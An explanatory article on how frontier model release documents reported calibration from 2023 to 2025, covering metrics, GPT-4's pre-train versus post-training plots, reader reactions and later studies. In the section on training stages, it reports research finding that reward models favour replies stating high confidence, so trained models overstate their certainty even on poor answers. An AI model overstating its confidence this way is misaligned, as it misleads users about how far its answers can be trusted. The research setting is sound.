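# Calibration Reporting in Frontier Model Technical Reports and System Cards, 2023 to 2025

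## What is calibration, and how is it measured?

Calibration is the match between a predictor's confidence and the share of its predictions that turn out right. A weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain on 100 days is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of them. Large language models can be tested the same way, by collecting all the answers a model gives with 70% confidence and counting how many are correct. Language models produce false statements as fluently as true ones, so a reliable confidence score would help a user decide which answers to check.

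OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, released with the model in March 2023, includes two calibration plots, one from before the last stages of training and one from after. Whether developers kept publishing such measurements depends partly on the definition used, since a plot, an error percentage or a general assurance could each be counted as "reporting calibration".

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual formal definition. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level $p$ between 0 and 1,

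$$P(\text{answer is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

If a system is perfectly calibrated, a hundred predictions at confidence 0.8 should include 80 correct ones. No real system is perfectly calibrated, and no finite test can check calibration at every confidence level $p$, so the measures below are all approximations.

Confidence here means the estimated probability that a given answer is correct. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from uncertainty, the spread of a model's predictions over all the answers it might give. Calibration is separate from accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. A model that answers 40% of questions correctly and always reports 40% confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though most of its answers are wrong. A model that is right 90% of the time but always reports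 100% confidence is more accurate and worse calibrated.

### Where a confidence score comes from

An image classifier outputs a probability with each label, but a language model outputs text, so researchers have to get its confidence in an answer some other way. They mostly use token probabilities, a confidence level written in the response, or how often the same answer appears when the question is repeated.

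Token probability is the probability a language model computes, at each step of writing, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software often reports its logarithm, or "logprob", so a probability of 0.90 appears as −0.105. This measure is nearly ideal for multiple-choice questions, because the model only has to reply A, B, C or D, and the probability of the letter is the probability of the answer. Free text is harder because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of a model that may name the capital of France as "Paris", as "It's Paris" or in a full sentence. Multiplying the token probabilities of a reply gives the probability of that exact wording, so three tokens at 0.9 each come to 0.73, and a longer sentence with the same content usually comes out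 lower. Researchers can correct for length, but the corrected score still reflects confidence in the wording more than in the fact. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, avoid some of this problem by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is true or false, and comparing the probabilities of those two tokens.

Stated confidence is a percentage that the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), which announced a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, describes a prompt that asks for a best guess and a percentage. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) also ask for a figure from 0% to 100% in *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions. Anyone who can send a prompt can use this method on almost any task, but the percentage is itself generated text and can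 change with the wording of the request.

To measure confidence by answer frequency, a researcher asks the same question many times, with some randomness in the model's sampling, and counts how often the same answer returns. If 80 out of 100 answers are identical, the model's confidence in that answer is 80%. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in the SimpleQA paper, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, asked each question 100 times and scored only the most frequent answer. They grouped replies by matching text, which can split "Paris" and "It's Paris" into two answers and so understate the model's confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues had a second language model reduce each reply to a short standard form before counting. Both approaches assume that variation between replies reflects uncertainty about the fact. A model that has absorbed a common misconception might give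 the same wrong answer all 100 times and be measured as 100% confident.

A model can do well on one of these signals and badly on another. Matta and colleagues tested one of Alibaba's Qwen models on 1,500 SimpleQA questions. Its calibration error, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst), was 0.251 by answer frequency, 0.700 by the true-or-false token method and 0.778 by stated confidence. The stated and token scores clustered near the extremes, mostly near certainty, whether or not the answers were right. Wei and colleagues found a similar split in OpenAI's o1-preview, whose stated confidence was higher than its accuracy, while its answer frequencies roughly matched its accuracy.

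Part of the explanation is that to state a percentage, the model needs usable information about its own reliability and has to turn that information into a sensible number. Answer frequency skips the second step. A calibration figure is hard to interpret unless the signal it measures is named, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that any evaluation should name the signal it tests. They add that users see only the generated text, so good token probabilities are little help to someone reading an overconfident reply.

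### How to build a calibration plot

Once each answer has a confidence score and a mark of right or wrong, the researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and computes the average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin. The researcher then plots each bin as a point, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence and points above it underconfidence.

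*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) includes a plot of this kind for practice questions from the US medical licensing exam, using token probability as the confidence signal. Where GPT-4's average probability was 0.96, 93% of its answers were right, so the point sits just under the diagonal. At a similar probability, only 55% of GPT-3.5's answers were right.

Such plots do not show how many answers each bin holds, as Guo and colleagues point out, so a large dip at 30% confidence might come from five answers. Researchers also choose how to divide the bins. Wei and colleagues divided stated confidence into 15 intervals of equal width, but answer frequency into 30 bins with roughly equal numbers of answers. Equal widths can leave some bins nearly empty when a model states 90% confidence or more for almost every answer. Equal counts avoid that, but they bunch the points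 wherever the scores cluster.

### Three error figures, with a worked example

A single number is easier to put in a table than a plot. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, half of them at 90% confidence and half at 60%, with these results:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

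$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in that bin, $n$ is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. In the example, half the answers have a gap of 0.20 and half have none, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

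Root mean square (RMS) calibration error squares each gap before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}.$$

The example gives √(0.5 × 0.04) = √0.02, or about 14 points. Phan and colleagues report this measure for Humanity's Last Exam, and later benchmarks have borrowed it. One of them, *TCSAlgBench* (2026), applies it to the confidence that models report while writing proofs in theoretical computer science.

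Squaring gives large gaps more weight. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) notes that the version with absolute gaps is a lower bound on the RMS version, so RMS error is always at least as large as ECE on the same bins. In the example, the ECE of 10 points and the RMS error of 14 points describe the same hundred answers. Comparing one developer's ECE with another's RMS error can therefore make the second model look worse only because the metrics differ.

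The choice of bins can also change the result. With all 100 answers in one wide bin, the average confidence is 75%, the accuracy is 65% and the RMS error is 10 points instead of 14 for the same model. Practice varies. *AugMix* (2019), an image-recognition paper, puts 100 predictions in each bin, while Matta and colleagues use 20 bins of equal width. In small bins, chance alone will push accuracy away from confidence, and these gaps cannot cancel out across bins when they are absolute or squared.

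The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between each confidence score $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better. In the example, each of the 35 right answers at 90% adds 0.01 and each of the 15 wrong ones adds 0.81. At 60%, the 30 right answers add 0.16 each and the 20 wrong ones add 0.36 each. The sum is 24.5, and dividing by 100 gives 0.245. Assigning 50% to every answer would score 0.25, so this model's confidence scores are barely better than that.

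*AugMix* also splits the Brier score into two terms, the square of the RMS calibration error and "refinement", which is the average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy) across confidence levels. In this example, the Brier score is 0.02 + 0.225 = 0.245. The 0.02 comes from overconfidence. The 0.225 would remain even if the model had written 70% instead of 90%, because the confidence levels still wouldn't show which answers within each group were wrong.

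### What a low error can hide

If the same model instead gave all 100 answers a confidence of 65%, its overall accuracy, every answer would fall into one bin, confidence would equal accuracy, and both ECE and RMS error would be exactly zero. Matta and colleagues use this constant predictor to show that calibration alone is not enough. Giving every answer the same confidence doesn't help a reader tell good answers from bad ones.

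The constant predictor has a Brier score of 0.2275, better than the original 0.245, because removing the overconfidence lowered the score more than losing the distinction between the two groups raised it. A model that assigned 70% to the first group and 60% to the second would score 0.225, better than either, but its ECE would be zero, the same as the constant predictor's.

Researchers call the missing property discrimination and often measure it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The constant predictor gets 0.5, the same as chance, and the original model gets about 0.55. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on how the scores are ranked, and adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend calibration, arguing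 that it distinguishes a model whose errors come with low confidence from one whose errors look like its correct answers. Making that distinction also requires discrimination, which a low ECE does not guarantee.

Calibration error is a poor measure of how often a model answers falsely. In one experiment in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), training a model only for low ECE pushed it towards random guessing, with an ECE near zero and an accuracy of 25%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes two extreme cases. A model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error, while one that is always right and always reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of 100%.

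Calibration also depends on which questions the model is asked. Suppose half the questions on a test are about history and half are about medicine, and a model that always states 65% confidence gets 80% of the history questions and 50% of the medicine questions right. Its calibration error is zero on the whole test but 15 points on each subject. Good calibration on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on a harder or narrower one.

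### Release documents and the five grades of disclosure

It also matters which version of a model a calibration figure describes. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, the version the public normally uses. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) names two common post-training methods: supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example replies, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements of replies to steer further training. Pre-training directly rewards accurate token probabilities, while RLHF rewards replies that people rate highly, so a well-calibrated base model may not stay well calibrated after post-training.

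Developers describe a new model in a release document, which may be a technical report, a system card (mainly about risks and safety tests) or a model card (often a shorter summary). They have wide discretion over what to include. The GPT-4 report, for example, includes a system card but omits the model's size and training method for competitive and safety reasons.

What a reader can learn about a model's calibration falls into five grades:

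- Grade 1: a calibration plot or error figure in the model's own release document, as with GPT-4.
- Grade 2: a plot or figure that the developer publishes elsewhere, such as OpenAI's SimpleQA results of October 2024.
- Grade 3: a plot or figure from outsiders. The Humanity's Last Exam results belong here; the organisers work mainly at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company.
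- Grade 4: counts of right, wrong and declined answers only, which include no confidence score to compare with accuracy.
- Grade 5: a remark in words, for instance that a new model is better at recognising what it does not know, with no number attached.

An accuracy score alone does not receive a grade. Hu and colleagues mention release documents that report accuracy on tests like SimpleQA but not whether the model's confidence matches its correctness.

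The grades reflect how directly a developer has disclosed a measurement, not how good the result is, so a system card reporting a 40-point calibration error would still get grade 1. Grade 1 is not always the best evidence, because outside evaluators have less reason to pick a flattering test and can run competing models through the same one. But they can rarely measure the base version of a closed model, so readers usually depend on the developer for a comparison of calibration before and after post-training.

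## What did the GPT-4 report show in 2023?

OpenAI's GPT-4 report covers calibration in two sentences and one figure in its limitations section. The figure shows that post-training raised the expected calibration error (ECE) about tenfold, from 0.007 to 0.074.

### The two plots

The questions come from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. Each question has four options, A to D, and OpenAI used the token probability of each letter as the model's confidence in that option. It sorted the options into bins by confidence and plotted the share of correct options in each bin. If the model is well calibrated, a bin of 1,000 options at around 15% confidence should contain about 150 correct ones, even though none is the model's first choice.

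The plots' titles label the two versions "pre-train" and "ppo". PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the reinforcement learning algorithm OpenAI used for RLHF, so the second plot shows the model after reinforcement learning.

In the report's text, OpenAI calls the pre-trained model "highly calibrated" and adds that calibration falls after post-training. The figure caption puts this more strongly, stating that "the post-training hurts calibration significantly." OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-4*, attributes the drop to "our current post-training process", which leaves open whether a different process would do less damage.

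Post-training made GPT-4's probabilities less reliable on one factual test but barely changed its average accuracy on the multiple-choice parts of OpenAI's exam collection, where the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. Scores on single exams changed much more, in both directions. AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7% and AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, though these are short tests (30 questions in the case of microeconomics). Post-training also brought a large improvement in accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that pairs questions with tempting false answers.

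### What counting all four options does

Most calibration measurements use only the answer the model chose. OpenAI counted all four options, which makes the reported calibration error of 0.074 lower than it would be under the usual method.

Take a model that always puts 100% on one option and 0% on the other three, and that gets 80 out of 100 questions right. Those questions have 400 options between them:

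| Options | Confidence | Number | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 100% | 100 | 80 | 20 points |
| Rejected | 0% | 300 | 20 | 6.7 points |

Counting only the chosen options gives an ECE of 20 points. Counting all four gives 100/400 × 20 + 300/400 × 6.7, or 10 points. Each wrong answer now adds to the error twice, once because the model was too confident in the option it chose and once because it gave too little to the correct one. But the total is divided by four times as many entries, so the result is half as large. For a fully certain model with accuracy $a$ on four-option questions,

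$$\text{ECE}_{\text{chosen}} = 1-a, \qquad \text{ECE}_{\text{all}} = \frac{1-a}{2}.$$

Near-total certainty occurs in practice. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that OpenAI's later model GPT-4o mini returned a probability of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and that GPT-4o did so on 22.7%.

The GPT-4 base model scored 86.4% on MMLU. By the formula, a model with that accuracy that was always 100% certain would have an ECE of 6.8 points when all options count, slightly below the post-trained model's 7.4 points. An error of 7.4 points is therefore large on this scale. It doesn't prove that post-trained GPT-4 was always certain, because other patterns of error can produce the same figure and the model's accuracy on these particular questions is unknown. If the chosen and rejected options fall into separate bins, and the errors within each group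 are in the same direction, the ECE for chosen answers alone would again be twice as high, at about 15 points.

Counting every option also makes it impossible for the model to be overconfident or underconfident on average. The four probabilities for a question add up to 100% and exactly one option is correct, so average confidence and average accuracy both equal 25%. Any overconfidence in the high bins has to be offset by underconfidence elsewhere. (This holds only approximately if the model gives some probability to tokens other than the four letters.)

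With wide bins, a low ECE can hide severe underconfidence. A model that always gives the correct option 26% and each of the other three just under 25% picks the right answer every time, so its confidence in its chosen answers is 74 points too low. But if all the options fall in a single bin from 20% to 30%, average confidence and accuracy are both 25% and the ECE is zero. GPT-4's bins are spread along the whole axis, so nothing this extreme happened there, but a low ECE across all options is still weaker evidence of good calibration than it looks.

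*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) distinguishes confidence ECE, which uses only the model's top answer, from class-wise ECE, which checks the probabilities for each class separately. The GPT-4 report's approach falls between the two, since it includes all four answer letters but pools them in one curve. A model that gave too much probability to A and too little to D could look well calibrated on a pooled curve, because the two errors can cancel within a bin.

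OpenAI's results also can't be compared directly with those in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, which appeared the same month, because that paper counted differently, using only the selected answer. It suggested that calibration may improve with scale. Both results can be true, since the paper compared two generations of model while OpenAI compared two stages of the same model.

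### What OpenAI left out

Besides GPT-4's size and training method, OpenAI left out ordinary details of the calibration test:

- **The questions.** The caption mentions only "a subset" of MMLU, without a number or a selection rule. The full test set has 14,042 questions, according to *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024).
- **The prompt.** OpenAI used five worked examples per prompt for its headline MMLU score but did not describe the prompt for the calibration plots.
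- **The bins.** There are no counts of how many options fall in each bin, and no error bars.
- **The accuracy.** OpenAI did not give the score of either version on the chosen questions.
- **The exact model.** For its exams OpenAI named dated versions of GPT-4, and in the system card it separated an early version from the one it launched. The calibration caption has only the "ppo" label.

The missing details about questions and prompts could matter a good deal, because the same model's score can change with either. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, GPT-4o answered 85% of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of a subset of 336 that the researchers had chosen to spread evenly across confidence levels. The same paper reports that GPT-3.5's accuracy on MMLU was 63% with no examples in the prompt and 71% with five. Neither result is about GPT-4's calibration.

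The subset presumably had many more than a hundred or so questions. Chance fluctuations tend to raise ECE, so an error as low as 0.007 would be unlikely on a sample that small, even for a perfectly calibrated model. OpenAI used the same subset for both versions, so an odd selection of questions would not by itself explain the gap between them, although it could make the gap larger or smaller than on the full benchmark.

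The report's most important omission is which stage of post-training harmed calibration. In the system card, OpenAI describes supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF. During RLHF, a GPT-4 classifier supplied extra rewards for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and OpenAI added comparison data meant to reduce false statements. Any of these could have shifted the probabilities. A third calibration plot, made after supervised fine-tuning and before PPO, would have helped separate their effects. The figure supports only the claim that post-training as a whole harmed calibration, though people often cite it as proof that RLHF does.

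### Earlier measurements at Anthropic and Stanford

Before the GPT-4 report, researchers had already found both good calibration in base models and poor calibration after RLHF. In July 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They tested Anthropic's models, the largest with 52 billion parameters, on several multiple-choice benchmarks including MMLU. The larger base models were well calibrated when the prompt showed lettered answer options, but their calibration got worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above".

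Kadavath and colleagues also tested a model after RLHF and initially found it badly calibrated. They largely fixed this by adjusting the temperature, a number that divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes extreme probabilities more moderate without changing the ranking of the options. The researchers used 2.5, which would turn a 99% to 1% split between two options into roughly 86% to 14%. Because one setting worked across their tests, most of the error seems to have been in the scale of the probabilities, and the model still separated likely answers from unlikely ones.

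That result matters for interpreting GPT-4's ECE of 0.074 after post-training. Post-training may have stretched the probabilities in a regular way, which a developer could correct with a single temperature adjustment, or it may have made them less informative, which no change of temperature would fix. OpenAI published neither a temperature-adjusted plot for GPT-4 nor any measure of discrimination, so the published results don't show which happened. The report added to Anthropic's work a direct numerical comparison of calibration before and after post-training, for the most capable model then available to the public.

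Stanford's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), released in November 2022 by Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, was an outside evaluation of 30 models from a range of developers. It made calibration one of seven standard metrics, alongside accuracy, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Its main calibration measure was expected calibration error (ECE), computed with ten bins holding equal numbers of predictions. HELM also reported how accurate a model was when it answered only the questions on which it was most confident, which helps show how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. ECE doesn't measure this.

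In HELM, the relationship between accuracy and calibration varied by task. More accurate models tended to be worse calibrated on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, but better calibrated on the science questions of OpenBookQA. HELM also provided a published method for routine calibration reporting four months before GPT-4 came out. Its weakness was that the Stanford team could test only the model versions that developers made available.

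### Calibration and overreliance in the system card

In the system card attached to the report, OpenAI discusses overreliance, a practical problem that calibration bears on, in which people trust the model when it is wrong. OpenAI warns that GPT-4 makes up facts more convincingly than earlier models did, partly because of its authoritative tone and partly because the errors can appear among accurate details. It also argues that false statements can become more dangerous as a model becomes more truthful, because someone who checks a few answers on a familiar subject and finds them right may stop checking on subjects they know less well.

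One of OpenAI's safeguards was hedging, or cautious language in the model's replies. But some of OpenAI's early studies suggested that hedging could backfire, because users came to trust the model for seeming careful. OpenAI also reports that GPT-4 does not always admit its limits accurately and that users may pay less attention to warnings over time.

These concerns are closely related to calibration, because a hedge helps the reader if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. A model that hedges every answer is no more useful than the constant predictor. Yet the overreliance section contains no calibration measurements, either of token probabilities or of the cautious wording that users see. At the end of the card, OpenAI lists calibration among the subjects on which it encourages more research. OpenAI's calibration plots describe probabilities that ChatGPT users in 2023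 would not have seen, so they provide little evidence about whether the hedges in GPT-4's replies were useful.

### How readers took the figure

Soon after the report came out, the difference between the model's internal probabilities and the confidence it states in words caused a dispute on an online forum. One commenter assumed that OpenAI had asked GPT-4 for an answer and then asked how likely that answer was to be right. On this reading, the post-trained model exaggerated its confidence because training had rewarded it for doing so. The commenter found it disturbing that training meant to align the model had made it worse at giving correct information.

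Another commenter replied that the plots almost certainly used the model's internal probabilities, and the first accepted the correction. The caption supports this, since it defines confidence as the logprob of each lettered choice. The figure is therefore not evidence that GPT-4 overstated the confidence it expressed in words. The second commenter guessed that stated confidence would be much worse calibrated than the base model's token probabilities, and about equally bad before and after RLHF, but OpenAI did not publish a test of this.

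The same commenter offered an explanation for the drop. A base model's probabilities predict what text comes next, while a post-trained model's probabilities are closer to a policy for what to write. Suppose the evidence in a model favours A over B by 80% to 20%. A helpful assistant should still answer A every time. Its token probability for A would then approach 100%, although A is right only 80% of the time.

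The two training objectives show why. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to A. Pre-training scores the logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually follows, so the expected score is

$$0.8\ln q + 0.2\ln(1-q),$$

which is highest at $q = 0.8$. If post-training instead gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, the expected reward is

$$0.8q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.2 + 0.6q,$$

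which is highest at $q = 1$. A scoring method that gives the best expected result for the true probability, as the logarithm does here, is known as a proper scoring rule. The simple reward isn't one.

Others in the discussion were not fully satisfied with this explanation. One argued that it would be better if RLHF did act as a proper scoring rule on factual questions, since developers could then rely on the token probabilities. Another said the explanation did not account for the second plot, where calibration held up much better between 10% and 40% confidence than between 60% and 90%. This objection is fair, because the middle bins would be empty if post-training had pushed every answer to certainty. The explanation is probably more accurate about the direction in which post-training pushed the model's confidence than about the result, and OpenAI disclosed too little about the training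 to say more.

It is also unclear why the base model was calibrated in the first place. One reader noted that people are often badly calibrated, so a model trained to imitate their writing might be expected to be badly calibrated too. Multiple-choice questions may be an exception, because the letter after "Answer:" in exam papers and study guides usually comes from an answer key, and answer keys are mostly right. Predicting that letter well is then almost the same task as estimating which option is correct. If this is the reason, there is less cause to expect good calibration in ordinary prose, because the prose a model learns from contains people's mistakes and misplaced certainty.

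Some readers were much more hopeful. In an online thread, they called the figure a bigger deal than most people had realised and predicted that it would be quite easy to stop models making things up by asking the model for its confidence and ignoring answers with low scores. This argument confuses the token probabilities measured in the plots with the confidence a model states when asked. It also relies on results for the base model, while the public was using the post-trained one. Even with the right signal, filtering would need good discrimination between correct and incorrect answers.

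The thread also described the post-trained model as generally underconfident. Several bins may well lie above the diagonal, but the model can't have been underconfident overall when all four options are counted.

A more cautious commenter objected to drawing a general conclusion from one test. Anyone can make a fallible forecaster look terrible by testing it only on false statements that it rates more than 50% likely to be true, since its accuracy on that set is zero by design. OpenAI's result therefore shows worse calibration on some MMLU questions but doesn't establish whether calibration also worsened on other subjects. The same commenter mistakenly thought that post-training had greatly improved accuracy on the same test. That improvement was on TruthfulQA, which appears in the chart just before the calibration plots.

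People continued to discuss the figure after the first reactions. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, listed the passage as a separate entry under the *'GPT calibration' tag* on his website, alongside full-length research papers such as Anthropic's. He also mentioned it in a comment on *Are language models good at making predictions*, a forum post about GPT-4's forecasts. The discussion there turned to a forecasting tournament in which the median human forecast was closer to the truth than GPT-4's on 18 of 23 questions. GPT-4's average Brier score was 0.20, against 0.07 for the human forecasters. Gwern noticed that GPT-4's forecasts clustered around 60% and linked this to what he called the "de-calibration result".

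The forecasts are only loosely linked to the MMLU figure. They were percentages that GPT-4 wrote out for events that had not yet happened, and they were underconfident. The forum's explanation of the MMLU figure implies the opposite problem, with token probabilities pushed towards 0% and 100%. Post-training might cause both problems, but a drop in one kind of calibration doesn't establish a drop in the other.

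## Did the GPT-4 result hold for other models?

Outside researchers have found that the token probabilities of several open models also become less calibrated after post-training, so the GPT-4 result was not unique to OpenAI. They disagree about which stage of post-training causes the loss and whether a model's stated confidence is better calibrated. The second question matters because, for many commercial models, outsiders now have little besides stated confidence from which to measure calibration.

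### Asking GPT-4 for a percentage

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) repeated OpenAI's comparison in *Just Ask for Calibration*, using the downloadable base and chat versions of Meta's Llama-2-70B. The chat version's token probabilities were generally worse calibrated than the base version's. Like OpenAI's plots, this comparison covers all of post-training, so it can't separate the effects of RLHF from those of the supervised fine-tuning before it.

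Their main question was whether a post-trained model could do better by writing its confidence down. They gave GPT-4 1,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 1,000 science exam questions (SciQ) and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, and computed the ECE for several kinds of confidence:

| Source of GPT-4's confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer frequency, 10 samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
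| Stated, with one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated, with four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

In the last row, GPT-4 had to list its four best guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers scored only the top guess. They took the idea from psychology research showing that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives.

The researchers had no token probabilities for GPT-4, so this result doesn't prove that its stated confidence beat them. The answer frequencies in the first row are a rough substitute. In ten samples, an answer with a true probability of 70% would appear five times or fewer in about one run out of seven. Doubling the number of samples made no meaningful difference for GPT-3.5, so noise is probably not the main explanation. The default settings for Anthropic's Claude models also distorted the frequencies by cutting off unlikely words,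 which makes the same answer appear more often.

Stated confidence didn't always give the lower error. On SciQ, Claude 1's error was 0.265 with stated confidence and 0.216 with answer frequency. GPT-3.5's error on the same questions rose from 0.234 to 0.340 when Tian and colleagues asked for the answer first and the probability in a second message. Changing the prompt format therefore affected the error about as much as some changes of method did.

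### Which stage of training does the damage?

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained models themselves, which let them measure calibration after each stage. They started from LLaMA-7B, a small base model from Meta, and applied instruction tuning (a form of supervised fine-tuning) and then PPO. They checked the calibration of the model's token probabilities on ordinary text, names in Wikipedia passages and MMLU.

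Instruction tuning worsened calibration, most with Alpaca, a set of examples written by an OpenAI model, and less with conversations written by volunteers. On MMLU, one pass through the volunteers' data improved calibration, but further passes made it worse. Reinforcement learning then left the calibration error roughly unchanged, even after three passes.

This result is weaker evidence in RLHF's favour than it seems. To save computing power, the researchers ran the reinforcement learning with LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights. They had already found that LoRA prevented most of the harm from instruction tuning, so it may have protected the model during reinforcement learning too. They also trained the reward model, which scores replies during PPO, on replies ranked by GPT-4 rather than by people. The experiment does show that instruction tuning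 can harm calibration without RLHF.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, looked at stated confidence instead and suspected that the reward model contributed to overconfidence. They took pairs of better and worse replies from a standard test set and attached made-up confidence scores. When two copies of one reply differed only in that score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with high confidence (7 to 10 out of 10) than to the one with low confidence (0 to 3). This held even when the reply was the worse of its original pair. A model trained on such rewards could learn to state high confidence even when its reply is poor.

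The effect of ordinary PPO on calibration was less clear than this mechanism suggests. The researchers describe a general decline in calibration, but when Llama3-8B answered directly, its ECE improved on four of the six datasets. On CommonsenseQA, for example, its ECE fell from 0.208 to 0.173 as accuracy rose from 72% to 76%. Mistral-7B's ECE rose on five of the six, but never by more than 0.02.

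A variant of the experiment is more convincing, because the ordinary PPO prompts did not ask for a confidence score and the reward model's bias therefore had little effect. Leng and colleagues kept the same reward model but added requests for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. Llama3-8B's error was then higher than after ordinary PPO on five of six datasets, rising from 0.425 to 0.548 on TruthfulQA. Its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.52 on all six, so its stated scores were almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers changed the training so that high confidence was rewarded only on replies scoring above a running average, the error on CommonsenseQA dropped to 0.046 with no loss of accuracy.

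*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* returns to token probabilities and blames poor calibration on preference training more broadly, including direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. If 70% of people prefer one reply, preference training tends to make the model favor it by much more than 70 to 30. The researchers argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is right.

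Four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters had ECEs ranging from 14.2% for Vicuna-7B to 20.1% for Mistral-7B on questions drawn from MMLU and two similar benchmarks. These figures count only the chosen answer, whereas GPT-4's published 7.4% counts all four options. Under the assumptions given earlier, GPT-4's ECE would be about 15% if only the chosen answer were counted, which is roughly similar to the open models' results.

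Adjusting the temperature removed between 42% and 60% of the error. A further round of fine-tuning on 3,000 multiple-choice questions reduced the error to between 2.4% and 6.5%, with slightly higher accuracy. But on a science benchmark outside the training set, adjusting the temperature alone worked as well or better for two of the four models. Much of the error therefore came from the scale of the probabilities, as in Anthropic's 2022 tests, and the same may be true of GPT-4.

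The researchers chose these four models because they were badly calibrated. They left out Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B, which was reasonably well calibrated in their tests. Their results show that the GPT-4 pattern occurs in other models and can be partly reversed, but they don't show how common it is.

### How much the choice of signal explains

Some of the disagreement arises because the findings concern different signals. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did little extra harm to the calibration of token probabilities, while the reward-model bias affects the confidence number a model writes at the end of a reply. Training could easily inflate that number while barely changing the probabilities of A, B, C and D, so both findings could be true of one model.

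*Restoring Calibration* attributes poor calibration to preference training, while the LLaMA-7B experiment found that preference training was mostly not responsible. Both used token probabilities, so the way they measured confidence can't explain the disagreement. The likelier reasons are that the LLaMA-7B experiment used gentle LoRA training and *Restoring Calibration* selected cases with poor calibration. Nobody has established which training stage hurt GPT-4's calibration, and the answer may well differ between developers' training recipes.

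Studies disagree more sharply over whether stated confidence is a better signal than token probability. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared stated confidence with real token probabilities on the same questions for five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, stated confidence was much worse for every model, the reverse of what Tian and colleagues found for GPT-4. Llama-3.2-3B had an error of 0.085 by token probability and 0.625 by stated confidence. Across the five models, the gap in error ranged from 0.286 to 0.582.

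Difficulty probably accounts for much of this. The five models answered only 16% to 29% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly but still reported high confidence. On easier benchmarks, the gap between confidence and accuracy went in both directions and was often near zero. Size may matter too, since these models are far smaller than the commercial ones in the 2023 study. Asking a model to state its confidence was reasonable for GPT-4 on trivia, but it isn't reliable for small models on hard questions.

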